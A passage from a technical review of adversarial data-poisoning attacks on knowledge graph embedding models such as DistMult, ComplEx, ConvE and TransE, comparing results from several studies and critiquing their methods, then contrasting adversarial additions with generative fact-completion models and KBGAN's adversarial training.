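Bhardwaj and colleagues attacked every test triple that the model ranked in the top ten. For DistMult, there were 1,315 such targets in WN18RR. The symmetry attacks added up to 2,630 triples, or 3 per cent of the training graph. The table shows the targets' MRR under the most damaging of the three decoy methods for each pattern. The random edits are additions in the target's neighbourhood.

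| Graph and model | Before | Random | CRIAGE | Zhang and colleagues | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | – | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | – | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
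| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.54 | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.63 | 0.60 | – | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The symmetry attack did far more damage than any other method to the three multiplicative models on WN18RR. The paper's claim to outperform earlier attacks in all cases is slightly too strong, because the symmetry attack only tied with Zhang and colleagues' attack for TransE on WN18RR and for ComplEx on FB15k-237. The inversion and composition attacks were often no better than random edits on the denser FB15k-237.

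The choice of decoy also mattered. The cosine method was the most damaging for DistMult on both graphs, even though it picks the entity that seems least likely to compete. It may have worked because DistMult gives the mirrored fact (o′, r, s) and the decoy (s, r, o′) the same score. Training on the mirrored fact therefore raises the decoy's score directly, so a low starting score matters little. In effect, the attacker adds the decoy backwards, where the filter doesn't catch it. If o′ also points away from o, moving the subject's vector to fit o′ lowers the target's score too. On WN18RR, the rank and cosine methods both cut Hits@1 from 0.85 to 0.32. MRR fell to 0.61 with the rank method and 0.57 with the cosine method, so some targets fell further in the ranking with the cosine method.

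### Why CRIAGE did no better than random edits

CRIAGE estimates how much a false fact would change the target's score, but its additions did no more damage here than random ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues found much the same in their later test on 100 targets that DistMult ranked first. On WN18RR, MRR fell from 1.00 to 0.98 with CRIAGE and to 0.99 with random additions. On FB15k-237, it fell from 1.00 to 0.66 with CRIAGE and to 0.65 with random additions.

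The change of graph can explain only part of the difference, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested CRIAGE on WN18 and YAGO3-10, and Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran it on WN18. In the latter's WN18 test, CRIAGE lowered DistMult's Hits@1 by 2 points more than random additions did, compared with nearly 5 points more in the original paper. It lowered ConvE's Hits@1 by 2 points less than random additions did.

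The targets also differed. CRIAGE had its largest effects on predictions that the model ranked first by the smallest margins, and the targets here were not chosen that way. Still, many of the FB15k-237 targets can't have been secure predictions, since DistMult ranked only 38 per cent of them first. CRIAGE had also beaten random edits over all test triples in its original experiments.

CRIAGE was designed for edits around the object, but Bhardwaj and colleagues extended it to edits around the subject as well. For ConvE, this could make the estimate unreliable, because the subject passes through the neural network and the score no longer has the simple form that the formula requires. For DistMult, subject and object are interchangeable, so the same formula should work on both sides, and the extension can't easily explain the failure there. The loss function can't easily explain it either, since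 all the models in this comparison used the cross-entropy loss that CRIAGE assumes.

Differences between the models are a likelier cause. DistMult's Hits@1 on WN18 was 93.1 per cent over all test triples in the CRIAGE paper, but 67 per cent here, even though these targets were all in the top ten. The version of the attack may also have mattered. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the published program with its default settings, which presumably run CRIAGE-Add. CRIAGE-FT, which raises the target's closest competitor and reduced Hits@1 more in the original tests, would have been a more relevant comparison for an attack that uses decoys.

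Zhang and colleagues' attack did slightly better. On the two graphs in the table and WN18, it lowered MRR more than random neighbourhood edits in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. Most of the gaps were 0.01 to 0.04, and Bhardwaj and colleagues reported the better of two versions each time, but the results favour the attack too consistently to be pure chance.

### Where composition helped the target

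The composition attack was meant to lower TransE's MRR on WN18RR, but it raised the MRR from 0.36 to at least 0.53 with every decoy method. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that TransE is sensitive to composition and that WN18RR has none, so adding the pattern improved the model's predictions in general. They also found that the attack had improved the decoys' ranks, as intended, along with those of the targets.

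WN18RR does have few composition patterns. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding*, counted 35, compared with 5,873 in FB15k-237. Of those 35, 31 had ten or fewer instances and 17 had only one. But the attack adds only the body of each composition, not the head, so the additions contain no complete example from which a model could learn the rule. The effect isn't limited to composition either, since the symmetry attack with soft truth decoys also raised TransE's MRR on WN18RR, to 0.57.

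TransE's Hits@1 was only 0.03 before the attack, which suggests another explanation. A symmetric relation forces TransE's displacement r close to zero, so the entity nearest to s + r is often s itself. The false triple (s, r, s) then ranks first, and the correct answer ranks second at best. Removing such false triples from the ranking would help many targets at once. The filter would have done this if, for example, some of the additions linked an entity to itself. Hits@1 rose to between 0.27 and 0.32 after the composition attacks and to 0.36 after the symmetry attack, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A simple check would be to search the added triples for such self-links.

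### Where inversion worked

Inverse relations were removed from WN18RR and FB15k-237, so the attacker had no real inverse to find. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore repeated the test on WN18, which still contains them. Inversion lowered ComplEx's MRR from 0.99 to 0.84 and symmetry lowered it to 0.89, while random neighbourhood edits left it at 0.99. On WN18RR, inversion had lowered ComplEx's MRR by only 0.04 more than random edits did.

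For the other models, restoring the inverse relations made little difference. Inversion left DistMult at 0.79 and ConvE at 0.78, each 0.01 below the result for random edits. TransE fell to 0.51, but random edits lowered it more, to 0.46.

ConvE evidently uses inverse relations. Its MRR over the full test set was 0.943 on WN18 in Dettmers and colleagues' experiments, but only 0.43 on WN18RR in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, and most of that difference must come from the inverse facts. The attack probably failed because it chose the wrong relations, as one would expect from the doubtful algebra of the multiplicative models.

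### Does a successful attack reveal what the model relies on?

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that if a model is sensitive to a pattern, attacks based on that pattern should be effective. They take the success of the symmetry attacks as a sign that all four models are sensitive to symmetry. This reverses the original argument, and the reversed version holds only if nothing else about the added triples could have caused the damage.

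With cosine decoys, the symmetry and inversion attacks choose the same decoy entities and differ only in the relation they add. This makes comparing them a useful control, though the paper doesn't discuss it. On WN18RR, the inversion attack has no true inverse to use, so the comparison shows how much the target's own relation matters.

| Model, WN18RR | MRR with the target's relation | MRR with the supposed inverse |
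|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| ComplEx | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| ConvE | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| TransE | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The relation matters for the multiplicative models, so the damage doesn't come from attaching a strange entity to the target alone. DistMult's symmetric scoring formula already made this certain. ConvE's formula isn't symmetric, but Bhardwaj and colleagues trained it with a single vector per relation for both directions. Unless the network otherwise distinguishes the two kinds of query, training it to find the subject of (?, r, s) also trains it to find the object of (s, r, ?). The attack may therefore have exploited a training choice that another version of ConvE wouldn't share.

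ComplEx can learn that a relation has a direction, so its result is more informative about the data. About a third of WN18RR's test triples have a mirror image. These were probably among the 47 per cent that ComplEx ranked in the top ten, so they could make up most of the targets. On FB15k-237, where mirrored facts are rare, the symmetry attack lowered ComplEx's MRR by only 0.03 more than random edits did.

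TransE is the clearest counterexample to the inference. According to the survey *Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2022), it can represent inversion and composition but not symmetry, yet symmetry was the most damaging pattern against it on all three graphs. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that the added triple (o′, r, s) makes the subject's vector a translation from o′, which moves that vector and changes the target's score. The 2019 attack uses the same mechanism, which doesn't depend on symmetry. On WN18RR, the supposed inverse was equally damaging, although the attacker may have chosen a relation as its own inverse if it had almost no displacement. The choice of relation did matter for TransE on the other two graphs, where the gaps were 0.04 and 0.10.

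The symmetry attack can succeed even through a relation that isn't symmetric, such as hypernym. In one attack on ComplEx, the WN18RR target that fell furthest was (date, hypernym, month). Bhardwaj notes that this triple has only 11 neighbours, while the hypernym triple that moved least has 146. The difference suggests that sparse evidence made the first target vulnerable, though two hand-picked cases aren't enough to establish this.

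Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote that claims about what the models had learned were hard to verify because no study had formally measured the inference patterns in the benchmarks. They overlooked *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020), which had reported how often symmetry, inversion and composition occur in WN18RR, FB15k-237 and YAGO3-10, and how reliably they hold.

Even exact counts wouldn't be enough, because a model can apply a rule much more widely than the data justify. If TransE fits (s, r₁, z), (z, r₂, o) and (s, r₃, o) perfectly, r₁ + r₂ must equal r₃, and the same composition follows for every other entity in the graph. Kim and Kim tested this on two rare patterns in FB15k-237. TransE barely distinguished true conclusions from false ones, placing the true ones only about 7 per cent closer on average. Real models don't fit every triple perfectly, but a pattern with only a few instances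 may still affect thousands of predictions.

A more direct test would use artificial graphs in which researchers decide which pattern supports each target. They could then attack the same targets through that pattern and through others, with the same decoys and number of additions. Bhardwaj and colleagues call for datasets that test specific patterns to varying degrees.

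## Which edits change the rankings across the whole graph?

The attacks described so far begin with a target. An untargeted attack tries to lower ranking quality over a whole test set that the attacker hasn't seen.

An untargeted attack has no target neighbourhood to search, so every training triple is a candidate for deletion. The attacker also needs another measure of importance, because influence is defined for a particular target. Untargeted attacks in the studies also make far more edits, equal to between 2 and 25 per cent of the training triples. A targeted attack that makes one edit for each of 100 targets in FB15k-237 edits the equivalent of 0.04 per cent.

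### Attacking the rules of a graph

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, measured importance with logical rules. Their attacker sees the training graph but not the test triples or the embedding model. A program called NCRL first learns rules such as

(x, born in, z) and (z, located in, y) ⇒ (x, born in, y)

and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1. To choose deletions, the attacker takes the 50 most confident rules for each relation and finds the triples in the graph that they imply. Suppose the graph contains (Mira, born in, Lugano), (Lugano, located in, Switzerland) and (Mira, born in, Switzerland). If the rule above has a confidence of 0.9, the last triple scores 0.9. When several rules imply the same triple, the attacker combines their confidences, for instance by taking the mean or the maximum. The triples with the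 highest scores are deleted first.

The rest of the graph already implies these triples, so deleting one removes little information about Mira. But each triple is also an example of the rule, and deleting enough of them may stop a model from applying the rule to other people.

For additions, the attacker takes the ten least confident rules for each relation and corrupts them by replacing one relation in the body. The attacker chooses the relation that most often occurs at the same entities as the original, because a random replacement would often produce a rule that never applies. For example, if "has job" replaced "located in", the same entity would have to be both a birthplace and a person. Applying the corrupted rules to the graph produces new triples, presumably false, and the attacker adds a sample of them. For DistMult on WN18RR, this method lowered MRR from 0.393 to 0.244, whereas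 MRR was 0.399 with random replacements.

Zhao and colleagues compared their attack with random edits and with the targeted attacks by Bhardwaj and colleagues. They adapted the targeted attacks by using random training triples as targets and TransE as the model. The table shows MRR over the full test set after edits equal in number to 10 per cent of the training triples. CompGCN is a graph neural network, which computes an entity's vector partly from its neighbours' vectors, and RNNLogic makes predictions with learned rules.

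| Graph and model | Before | Random deletions | Rule-based deletions | Random additions | Rule-based additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.267 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.231 | 0.257 | 0.239 |
| FB15k-237, CompGCN | 0.352 | 0.304 | 0.317 | 0.346 | 0.348 |
| FB15k-237, RNNLogic | 0.331 | 0.292 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.324 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.202 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.154 |
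| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.393 | 0.355 | 0.334 | 0.396 | 0.244 |
| WN18RR, CompGCN | 0.464 | 0.405 | 0.376 | 0.444 | 0.458 |
| WN18RR, RNNLogic | 0.464 | 0.403 | 0.329 | 0.441 | 0.394 |

On FB15k-237, choosing deletions by rules made little difference except for the two models that learn rules themselves, RNNLogic and NCRL. Random deletions did slightly more harm to CompGCN. On WN18RR, rule-based deletions left all seven tested models with a lower MRR than random deletions did, and the adapted targeted attacks did less harm than random deletions to most of them. The largest drop was RNNLogic's, at 29 per cent. (The paper's text gives 20.97 per cent, which doesn't match its results table.)

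The rule-based additions cut DistMult's MRR on WN18RR by 38 per cent but its Hits@10 by only 10 per cent, so most of the answers that lost first place must have stayed in the top ten. Single additions on WN18RR produced a similar pattern, probably by creating a few new competitors to the correct answer.

The attack takes its rules from NCRL, which is also one of the seven models under attack, so the attacker has an advantage against that model. Additions cut NCRL's Hits@10 on WN18RR by 28 per cent. The drop was still 21 per cent with rules from RNNLogic, so the overlap explains only part of it. The results have no error bars, and random deletions raised NCRL's MRR on both graphs, by 0.015 and 0.033, so small differences are weak evidence, at least for that model.

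Most models lost more from deletions than from additions. *Less is More* (2024) reports a similar result for a model that reasons over a small part of the graph at a time. Adding random triples equal to half the training data barely changed the model's MRR, while deleting true triples lowered it sharply. TransE on FB15k-237 is an exception, where random additions did as much harm as rule-based ones.

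### How well a model separates a fact from its competitors

In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani and colleagues studied what distinguishes influential triples from the rest. They counted a triple as influential if adding or removing it made ranking quality better or worse. They looked at how well a trained model already ranked each training triple, rather than learning rules.

For a training triple (s, r, o), they keep s and r fixed and score every entity as a possible object. The competitors are the entities that don't form a training triple with s and r. The 99th percentile of the competitors' scores sets a boundary, b, and

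separation margin = score(s, r, o) − b(s, r)

Suppose the training graph lists three languages for Mira, and 1,000 other entities are candidate answers to the query (Mira, speaks, ?). If ten of these candidates score above 6.2 and the rest score below it, the boundary is about 6.2.

| Training triple | Score | Separation margin |
|---|---|---|
| Mira, speaks, French | 9.0 | +2.8 |
| Mira, speaks, Italian | 6.5 | +0.3 |
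| Mira, speaks, Romansh | 5.1 | −1.1 |

A positive margin doesn't guarantee first place, since as many as ten competitors could still score higher than Italian. In WN18RR, 1 per cent of the entities is about 400, so a triple could have a positive margin and rank 400th. In Nations, which has 14 entities, the boundary is close to the best competitor's score.

Memariani and colleagues use margins because raw scores aren't comparable between queries. Subtracting the boundary corrects for a query whose scores are all high, but not for one whose scores are widely spread. They then sort the training triples from all queries into one list, so queries with widely spread scores can fill both ends of it.

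### Deleting from five parts of the list

Five strategies choose deletions from the sorted list. "Lowest" and "highest" delete triples from the bottom and top of the list, respectively, until they reach the budget. "Low-mid", "mid" and "mid-high" delete evenly spaced triples from the 20–40, 40–60 and 60–80 per cent ranges of the list. With a budget of 10 per cent in UMLS, a graph of biomedical concepts with 5,216 training triples, "lowest" deletes the bottom 522 and "mid" deletes every second triple in the middle fifth. A sixth strategy deletes the same number at random.

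"Mid" describes a triple's position among the other triples, which may be far from the boundary. DistMult's average margin on WN18RR was +13.4, so a typical triple there scored far above the boundary. RotatE, which treats a relation as a rotation, had an average margin of −3.65 on UMLS, which is below the boundary.

Memariani and colleagues tested six models on seven graphs with budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 per cent. The models were DistMult, ComplEx, RotatE, TransH, MuRE and Keci. TransH is a relative of TransE that first projects entities onto a plane for each relation, MuRE rescales and shifts entity vectors, and Keci generalises DistMult and ComplEx. The graphs included CoDEx-S, a subset of Wikidata, and NELL-995-h100, whose facts a program extracted.

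The most harmful deletions usually came from the three middle regions. The table gives examples at a budget of 10 per cent, along with the results for additions. Each figure is the largest change in MRR from any of the six strategies, relative to the model trained on the unedited graph.

| Graph and model | Largest loss, deletions | Largest loss, additions | Largest gain, additions |
|---|---|---|---|
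| Nations, TransH | −11.1% | −6.2% | +18.2% |
| UMLS, DistMult | −24.7% | −7.3% | +0.2% |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | −11.2% | −6.0% | +2.7% |
| CoDEx-S, DistMult | −15.3% | −0.1% | +11.4% |
| NELL-995-h100, MuRE | −6.5% | −5.3% | +6.9% |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | −22.3% | −1.5% | +7.5% |
| WN18RR, TransH | −14.7% | −14.2% | 0.0% |

In 41 of the 42 combinations of graph and model, the worst deletions at this budget did more harm than the worst additions. The exception was Keci on NELL-995-h100, where deletions caused a loss of 11.5 per cent and additions a loss of 12.1 per cent.

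### Choosing edits without the target model's scores

An attacker may not be able to see the target model's scores, so Memariani and colleagues repeated the experiments with margins from a group of other models, called proxies. Models score on different scales, so the attacker converts each proxy's margins into percentile ranks and averages them. A triple at the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles for three proxies averages 50, as does one at the 5th, 50th and 95th. The middle of the combined list therefore mixes triples that all the proxies separate moderately well with triples on which they disagree.

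The worst deletions chosen through proxies did about as much harm as those chosen with the target's own scores. At a budget of 10 per cent, they did more harm in 18 of the 42 combinations, less in 19 and the same in 5. On WN18RR, using proxies did clearly more harm to some models. DistMult, for example, lost 30.6 per cent when the deletions were chosen through proxies and 17.9 per cent when they were chosen with its own scores.

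Memariani and colleagues conclude that margins capture something common to link prediction models in general. They don't name the proxies, and the test would be weaker if the target model were among them. The results could also be similar because it mattered little which triples the attacker deleted, so hiding the scores made little difference.

### How much of the loss comes from the choice of triples?

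Five of the six strategies use margins. Even if margins had no effect, one of these five would cause the largest loss in about five-sixths of the comparisons, and one of the three middle regions would do so in half of them. Memariani and colleagues report that random deletion was rarely the most harmful, but they don't test whether the middle regions caused the largest loss more often than expected by chance.

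Some of the largest losses are identical in the target and proxy results. With a budget of 10 per cent, DistMult loses 24.7 per cent on UMLS in both sets. Keci loses 60.9 per cent on FB15k-237 in both, and the losses for DistMult, ComplEx and Keci on NELL-995-h100 all match at a budget of 8 per cent. The target's margins and the proxies' margins would hardly ever select the same triples, but random deletion doesn't use margins, so the same random run could appear in both sets. If that explains the matches, random deletion did the most harm in these cases, and DistMult's loss on UMLS is the effect of deleting a random tenth of the triples.

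Another weakness is that each result seems to compare only one training run on an edited graph with one on the original. Seven graphs, six models, five budgets, six strategies and two kinds of edit give 2,520 configurations. Doubling this for the proxies and adding 42 models trained on unedited graphs gives 5,082, exactly the number of experiments Memariani and colleagues report.

Random variation between training runs shouldn't matter much for most models. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, five runs of DistMult on FB15k-237 with different random seeds had a mean MRR of 0.312 and a standard deviation of 0.002, less than 1 per cent of the mean. But for RotatE on WN18RR, the standard deviation was 12 per cent of the mean. Picking the worst of several runs makes this variation look like damage from the edits. The worst of six runs that differ only by chance is, on average, about 1.3 standard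 deviations below their mean, so RotatE would appear to lose about 15 per cent even if the edits had no effect. Its reported loss on WN18RR at 10 per cent is 18.1 per cent.

Keci wasn't in that seed study, but its results on FB15k-237 look unstable. As the budget rose from 2 to 10 per cent, its largest losses from deletion were 10.1, 7.8, 23.7, 12.3 and 60.9 per cent. Deleting more triples should do more harm, so a loss that halves and then grows fivefold is probably due to training runs that went badly. On UMLS, the loss grew with every increase in the budget for all six models. This shows that deleting triples harms the models there, but not that the middle triples matter most.

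### Why middle facts might matter more

Memariani and colleagues suggest that removing the triples with the lowest margins changes little because the model has barely learned them. Triples with the highest margins may have so much support from other triples that removing them also changes little. Removing triples with intermediate margins would then affect the rankings more, because the model has learned them but other triples support them less.

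They didn't measure how much support each triple had, so this explanation is untested. Deleting high-margin triples that have no mirrored fact and no rule implying them would test it. If support from other triples is what protects a high-margin fact, these deletions should do as much harm as deleting triples from the middle of the margin range.

In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues give stronger evidence that the choice of triples matters. They sorted training triples by raw score, divided them into ten equal groups, and corrupted some triples in one group by replacing the subject, relation or object at random. They ran each setting with six random seeds and compared the results with those from corrupting triples anywhere in the graph.

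With 6 per cent of the triples corrupted, DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237 fell by 12.4 per cent for the most harmful group and 8.2 per cent for random corruption. On UMLS the falls were closer, at 16.5 and 14.7 per cent. The comparison is biased towards the chosen edits because it sets the worst of ten groups against a single random baseline. Even so, random corruption did more harm than any of the ten groups in 5 of the 120 settings.

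Paired tests on runs with the same seeds give a better comparison. In the three denser graphs (Kinship, UMLS and FB15k-237), the corruptions that did significantly more harm than the random baseline were mostly in the middle-to-high score groups, and less often in the top group. With so many comparisons, some would be significant by chance, but chance wouldn't concentrate them in the same part of the list.

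In the sparse graphs, NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR, corrupting triples with low-to-middle scores was more often the most harmful. Memariani and colleagues suggest that a low-scoring triple in these graphs may be one of the few facts about its entity, so the model has little else to learn from. The study corrupts triples instead of deleting them and sorts by score instead of margin, so it doesn't directly contradict *Mind The Margins*. But its results make it unlikely that triples in the middle are the most influential in every graph.

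### Harmful and helpful additions

Memariani and colleagues choose additions in *Mind The Margins* by taking a random training triple and replacing its object with one of the competitors. The "lowest" strategy uses the competitor with the lowest score for the triple's subject and relation, and "highest" uses the one with the highest. The other three strategies draw from the regions between them. The random baseline picks any object that doesn't form a known triple.

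The largest losses usually came from low-margin additions. Training on such a triple forces the model to raise the score of an object it had ranked near the bottom, which can disturb the vectors that other predictions use. The largest gains most often came from the "highest" additions. Memariani and colleagues explain that some of these may be true facts missing from the graph, in which case the attack helps complete it.

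The gains have two other possible explanations. One is that some of the added triples may be test facts, since the attacker checks only that they aren't in the training graph. The model would then train on a few of the answers it later has to predict. This would help mainly with queries that hide the subject, because a query that hides the object has little room to improve if the correct object was already the model's best choice outside the training data.

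The filter could also raise MRR, as it may have done for TransE in the composition attacks. The paper doesn't specify whether the filter removes only triples in the original graph or also those added by the attack. If it also removes added triples, adding a false triple that outranks the correct answer improves the correct answer's rank. Random additions would rarely have this effect, because a random object seldom ranks above the correct one, so comparing the gains with those from random additions can't rule out the filter as a cause. Evaluating every model with the original filter, after removing test facts from the additions, would settle both questions.

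The largest gain from a model's own scores was 18.2 per cent, for TransH on Nations, but this is weak evidence because Nations has only 201 test triples and the other five models gained between 1.0 and 4.6 per cent there at the same budget. TransH gained only 3.9 per cent when additions were chosen through proxies. For three of the other models, the largest gain and the largest loss on Nations were nearly equal, as one would expect if the edits had no effect and the runs differed only by chance. MuRE, for example, gained 4.0 per cent with one strategy and lost 4.0 per cent with another.

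The gains for ComplEx on NELL-995-h100 are more convincing. They were between 2.9 and 8.9 per cent at every budget with the model's own scores, and rose steadily from 4.1 to 20.0 per cent with the proxies. Random variation between runs is unlikely to produce such a steady rise, although leaked test facts or the filter could.

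## How do adversarial additions differ from generated facts?

Some of the additions in *Mind The Margins* improved a model's rankings, perhaps because they were true facts that the graph lacked. Generative approaches are designed to find such facts by producing plausible triples. An attack and a generative approach can therefore add the same triple to a graph for different reasons. Researchers also test the two differently and use their output for different purposes.

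### Two ways to choose from the same candidates

Suppose a graph doesn't record where Mira was born, and the target is again (Mira, speaks, Italian), which the embedding model ranks first. The table lists three possible answers to (Mira, was born in, ?), with illustrative numbers. Plausibility is the probability that a generative model assigns to the triple. The last column is the target's rank after someone adds the triple and retrains the embedding model.

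| Candidate triple | Plausibility | Target's rank after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mira, was born in, Bellinzona | 0.60 | 1 |
| Mira, was born in, Zurich | 0.25 | 3 |
| Mira, was born in, Osaka | 0.01 | 9 |

The generative model proposes Bellinzona, an Italian-speaking Swiss town. An attacker who can add one triple chooses Osaka. Write G for the graph, x for a triple that it lacks and t for the target. The two choices are then

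generated fact = the x with the highest P(x | G)

adversarial addition = the x with the largest score(t, trained on G) − score(t, trained on G + x)

The second line is the objective that Pezeshkpour and colleagues set for CRIAGE-Add. It doesn't include the probability of x, and the first line doesn't include the target. In CRIAGE's formula, an improbable triple shifts the object's vector more, but this matters to the attacker only because it increases the damage.

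Neither formula includes whether x is true. A generative approach uses plausibility as a proxy for truth, while an attacker doesn't need the triple to be either true or false. Suppose Mira was born in Zurich. The generative model's proposal is then wrong, although it was the best guess from the graph. An attacker who rejected triples with a plausibility below 0.1 to avoid suspicion would add the Zurich triple, which is true, and damage the target.

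### How models generate facts

A sequence model generates its answer one piece at a time, as a language model generates a sentence. KGT5, the model in *Sequence-to-Sequence Knowledge Graph Completion and Question Answering* (2022), takes a query such as (Mira, was born in, ?) as text and generates the missing entity as text. It has the same architecture as the small language model T5-small but is trained from scratch.

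*Autoregressive Models for Knowledge Graph Generation* (Thanapalasingam, Vozikis and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARK, a model that generates several related triples together. ARK treats a small graph as a list (subject, relation, object, subject, and so on) and predicts each item from the items before it, so later triples can depend on earlier ones. For example, it can learn not to generate an end date of 2005 for a president's term after generating a start date of 2009. Triples in a graph have no meaningful order, so Thanapalasingam and colleagues shuffle them during training.

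They also built a variational version, SAIL. Its encoder turns a graph into a probability distribution over short vectors, and its decoder generates a graph from a vector sampled from that distribution. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises distributions that are far from a standard normal one. After training, SAIL can generate a new graph by decoding a vector sampled from the standard normal distribution. From the point halfway between the vectors of a Western and a romantic comedy, the decoder generated a graph of a film with comedy and horror among its genres.

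*DiffTSP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which learns to undo damage to data. The method sets aside a fifth of a graph's triples, deletes a random share of that fifth, and trains a network to restore the deleted triples from all those that remain. To find missing facts, it starts from the observed graph and runs for 20 steps. At each step, the network re-estimates which triples are missing, and the program has a set probability of adding each triple the network accepts. In the paper's settings, this probability is 1/20 at the first step, 1/19 at the second and 1 at the last. Triples added early stay in place and inform later predictions.

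Large language models can also propose facts they learned from text. *GenIC* (2025) uses one to complete an entity's entry, with the help of entity types and descriptions. *GenSPARQL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a language model while a database query is running. If a user asks where certain novelists were born and the graph lacks some of the birthplaces, the model supplies the missing names. A similarity search then matches each name to an entity in the graph. It matched 83 per cent of the entities that three language models named, with one incorrect match. That figure measures only the matching, so a wrong birthplace could still count as a correct match.

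### What counts as success

Researchers judge an attack by the target's rank after retraining. They would like to judge a generated fact by whether it is true, but the test set contains only some of the true facts missing from the graph. Under the closed-world assumption, every triple outside the known data counts as false. Under the open-world assumption, such a triple is unknown until someone checks it, as *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020) explains. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2026) also treat unobserved triples as unknown in *Unifying Deductive and Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs with Masked Diffusion Model*. Their model can generate answers to a query, or generate a query that would explain a given set of answers.

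*Start from Zero* (2024) proposes a compromise between the two assumptions. A proposal that isn't in the test set counts as false only if the known data link the same two entities by a sufficiently different relation. If the data include (Mira, married to, Joe), the proposal (Mira, employs, Joe) may count as false. If the data contain no link between Mira and Joe, the proposal counts as neither true nor false. The rule can mislabel true facts, since some people employ their spouses.

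DiffTSP's results depend heavily on the choice of assumption. On the Wiki79k graph, it proposed an average of 7,472 triples, of which 3,472 were in the test set. The closed-world assumption counts all the others as false, so 46 per cent of the proposals were correct. The compromise rule counts only 883 as false and leaves 3,117 unclassified, so 80 per cent of the classified proposals were correct. DiffTSP found 22 per cent of the 15,843 test facts. The paper reports this as 0.468 because the standard recall measure for this task takes the square root of that share.

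Guan and colleagues tested DiffTSP on CFamily, a graph of family relationships, under the closed-world assumption. It proposed 2,453 triples, of which 1,657 (68 per cent) were correct. They also cite an earlier test in which the language model GPT-4o got 179 of 1,276 right (14 per cent). GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current language models.

Thanapalasingam and colleagues instead check whether a generated graph obeys rules, such as a director being a person, and whether it is absent from the training and validation data. On a dataset of films, 99.24 per cent of ARK's graphs obeyed the rules, and all of those were new. But the authors acknowledge that a valid triple can be false. A graph that gave a real film an invented cast could pass both tests.

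Guan and colleagues also checked the proposed triples for conflicts, such as combinations of relations that rarely or never link the same two people in the training data. On CFamily, they found conflicts in 3.9 per cent of cases for DiffTSP and 20.9 per cent for GPHT, an earlier method for the same task. A related check is whether an entity appears in incompatible roles. CRIAGE's addition that treats Amsterdam as a gender would presumably fail this check, but the attack still succeeds if the target's rank falls.

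People want to keep a generated fact, either in the graph or as the answer to a question, but an adversarial addition is no longer needed once the model has trained on it. Researchers who run these attacks use the resulting change in rank to measure how sensitive the model is.

### When a "fake" fact may be true

Pezeshkpour and colleagues call their additions "fake facts", but their method selects triples missing from the graph without checking whether they are false. This hardly matters for most of their published examples, which are obviously false, such as a triple in which an airport has politicians.

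Decoys are a more serious problem. CRIAGE-FT and one of the methods by Bhardwaj and colleagues promote close competitors of the target. These are the unobserved triples that the model scores as most plausible, so they should be true more often than random ones. DiffTSP's results support this, since at least 46 per cent of its proposals on Wiki79k were true. The share among decoys is probably much lower, because the filter has removed the test and validation facts.

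Suppose Spanish is the decoy for (Mira, speaks, Italian), and Mira does speak Spanish. If the attack makes the model rank Spanish above Italian, the experiment counts this as damage. The filter would have prevented this if the graph had included the fact that Mira speaks Spanish. Some of the measured damage may therefore come from facts missing from the benchmark. Checking a sample of decoys by hand would show how much.

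### Adversarial training leaves the graph alone

The word "adversarial" also describes training methods in which two programs compete so that one improves. Neither method below changes the graph.

Cai and Wang (2017), in *KBGAN*, wanted better negative examples. Random replacement often gives nonsense such as (New Orleans, located in, Star Trek), which a model can reject just because Star Trek is not a place. It would learn more from (New Orleans, located in, Florida), which is false but has the right kind of object.

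KBGAN trains two embedding models together. The discriminator is the model that Cai and Wang want to improve, either TransE or a relative called TransD. The generator, either DistMult or ComplEx, chooses negative examples for it. For each true triple, the program draws 20 random corruptions and turns the generator's scores, g, into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ)

The generator then samples one corrupted triple, and the discriminator learns to give it a greater distance than the true triple. The generator's reward is the negative of the corrupted triple's distance, so the reward is higher when the discriminator rates that triple as more plausible.

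The generator can't learn from this reward by ordinary gradient descent, because picking one triple from a list isn't a smooth operation. Cai and Wang use a reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE, which moves the generator's parameters in the direction

(reward − average reward) × ∇ log p

Here p is the probability of the triple the program picked. Suppose the average reward is −6. If the program picks Florida and the discriminator gives it a distance of 2, the reward is −2 and Florida becomes more likely. If it picks Star Trek at a distance of 9, the reward is −9 and Star Trek becomes less likely.

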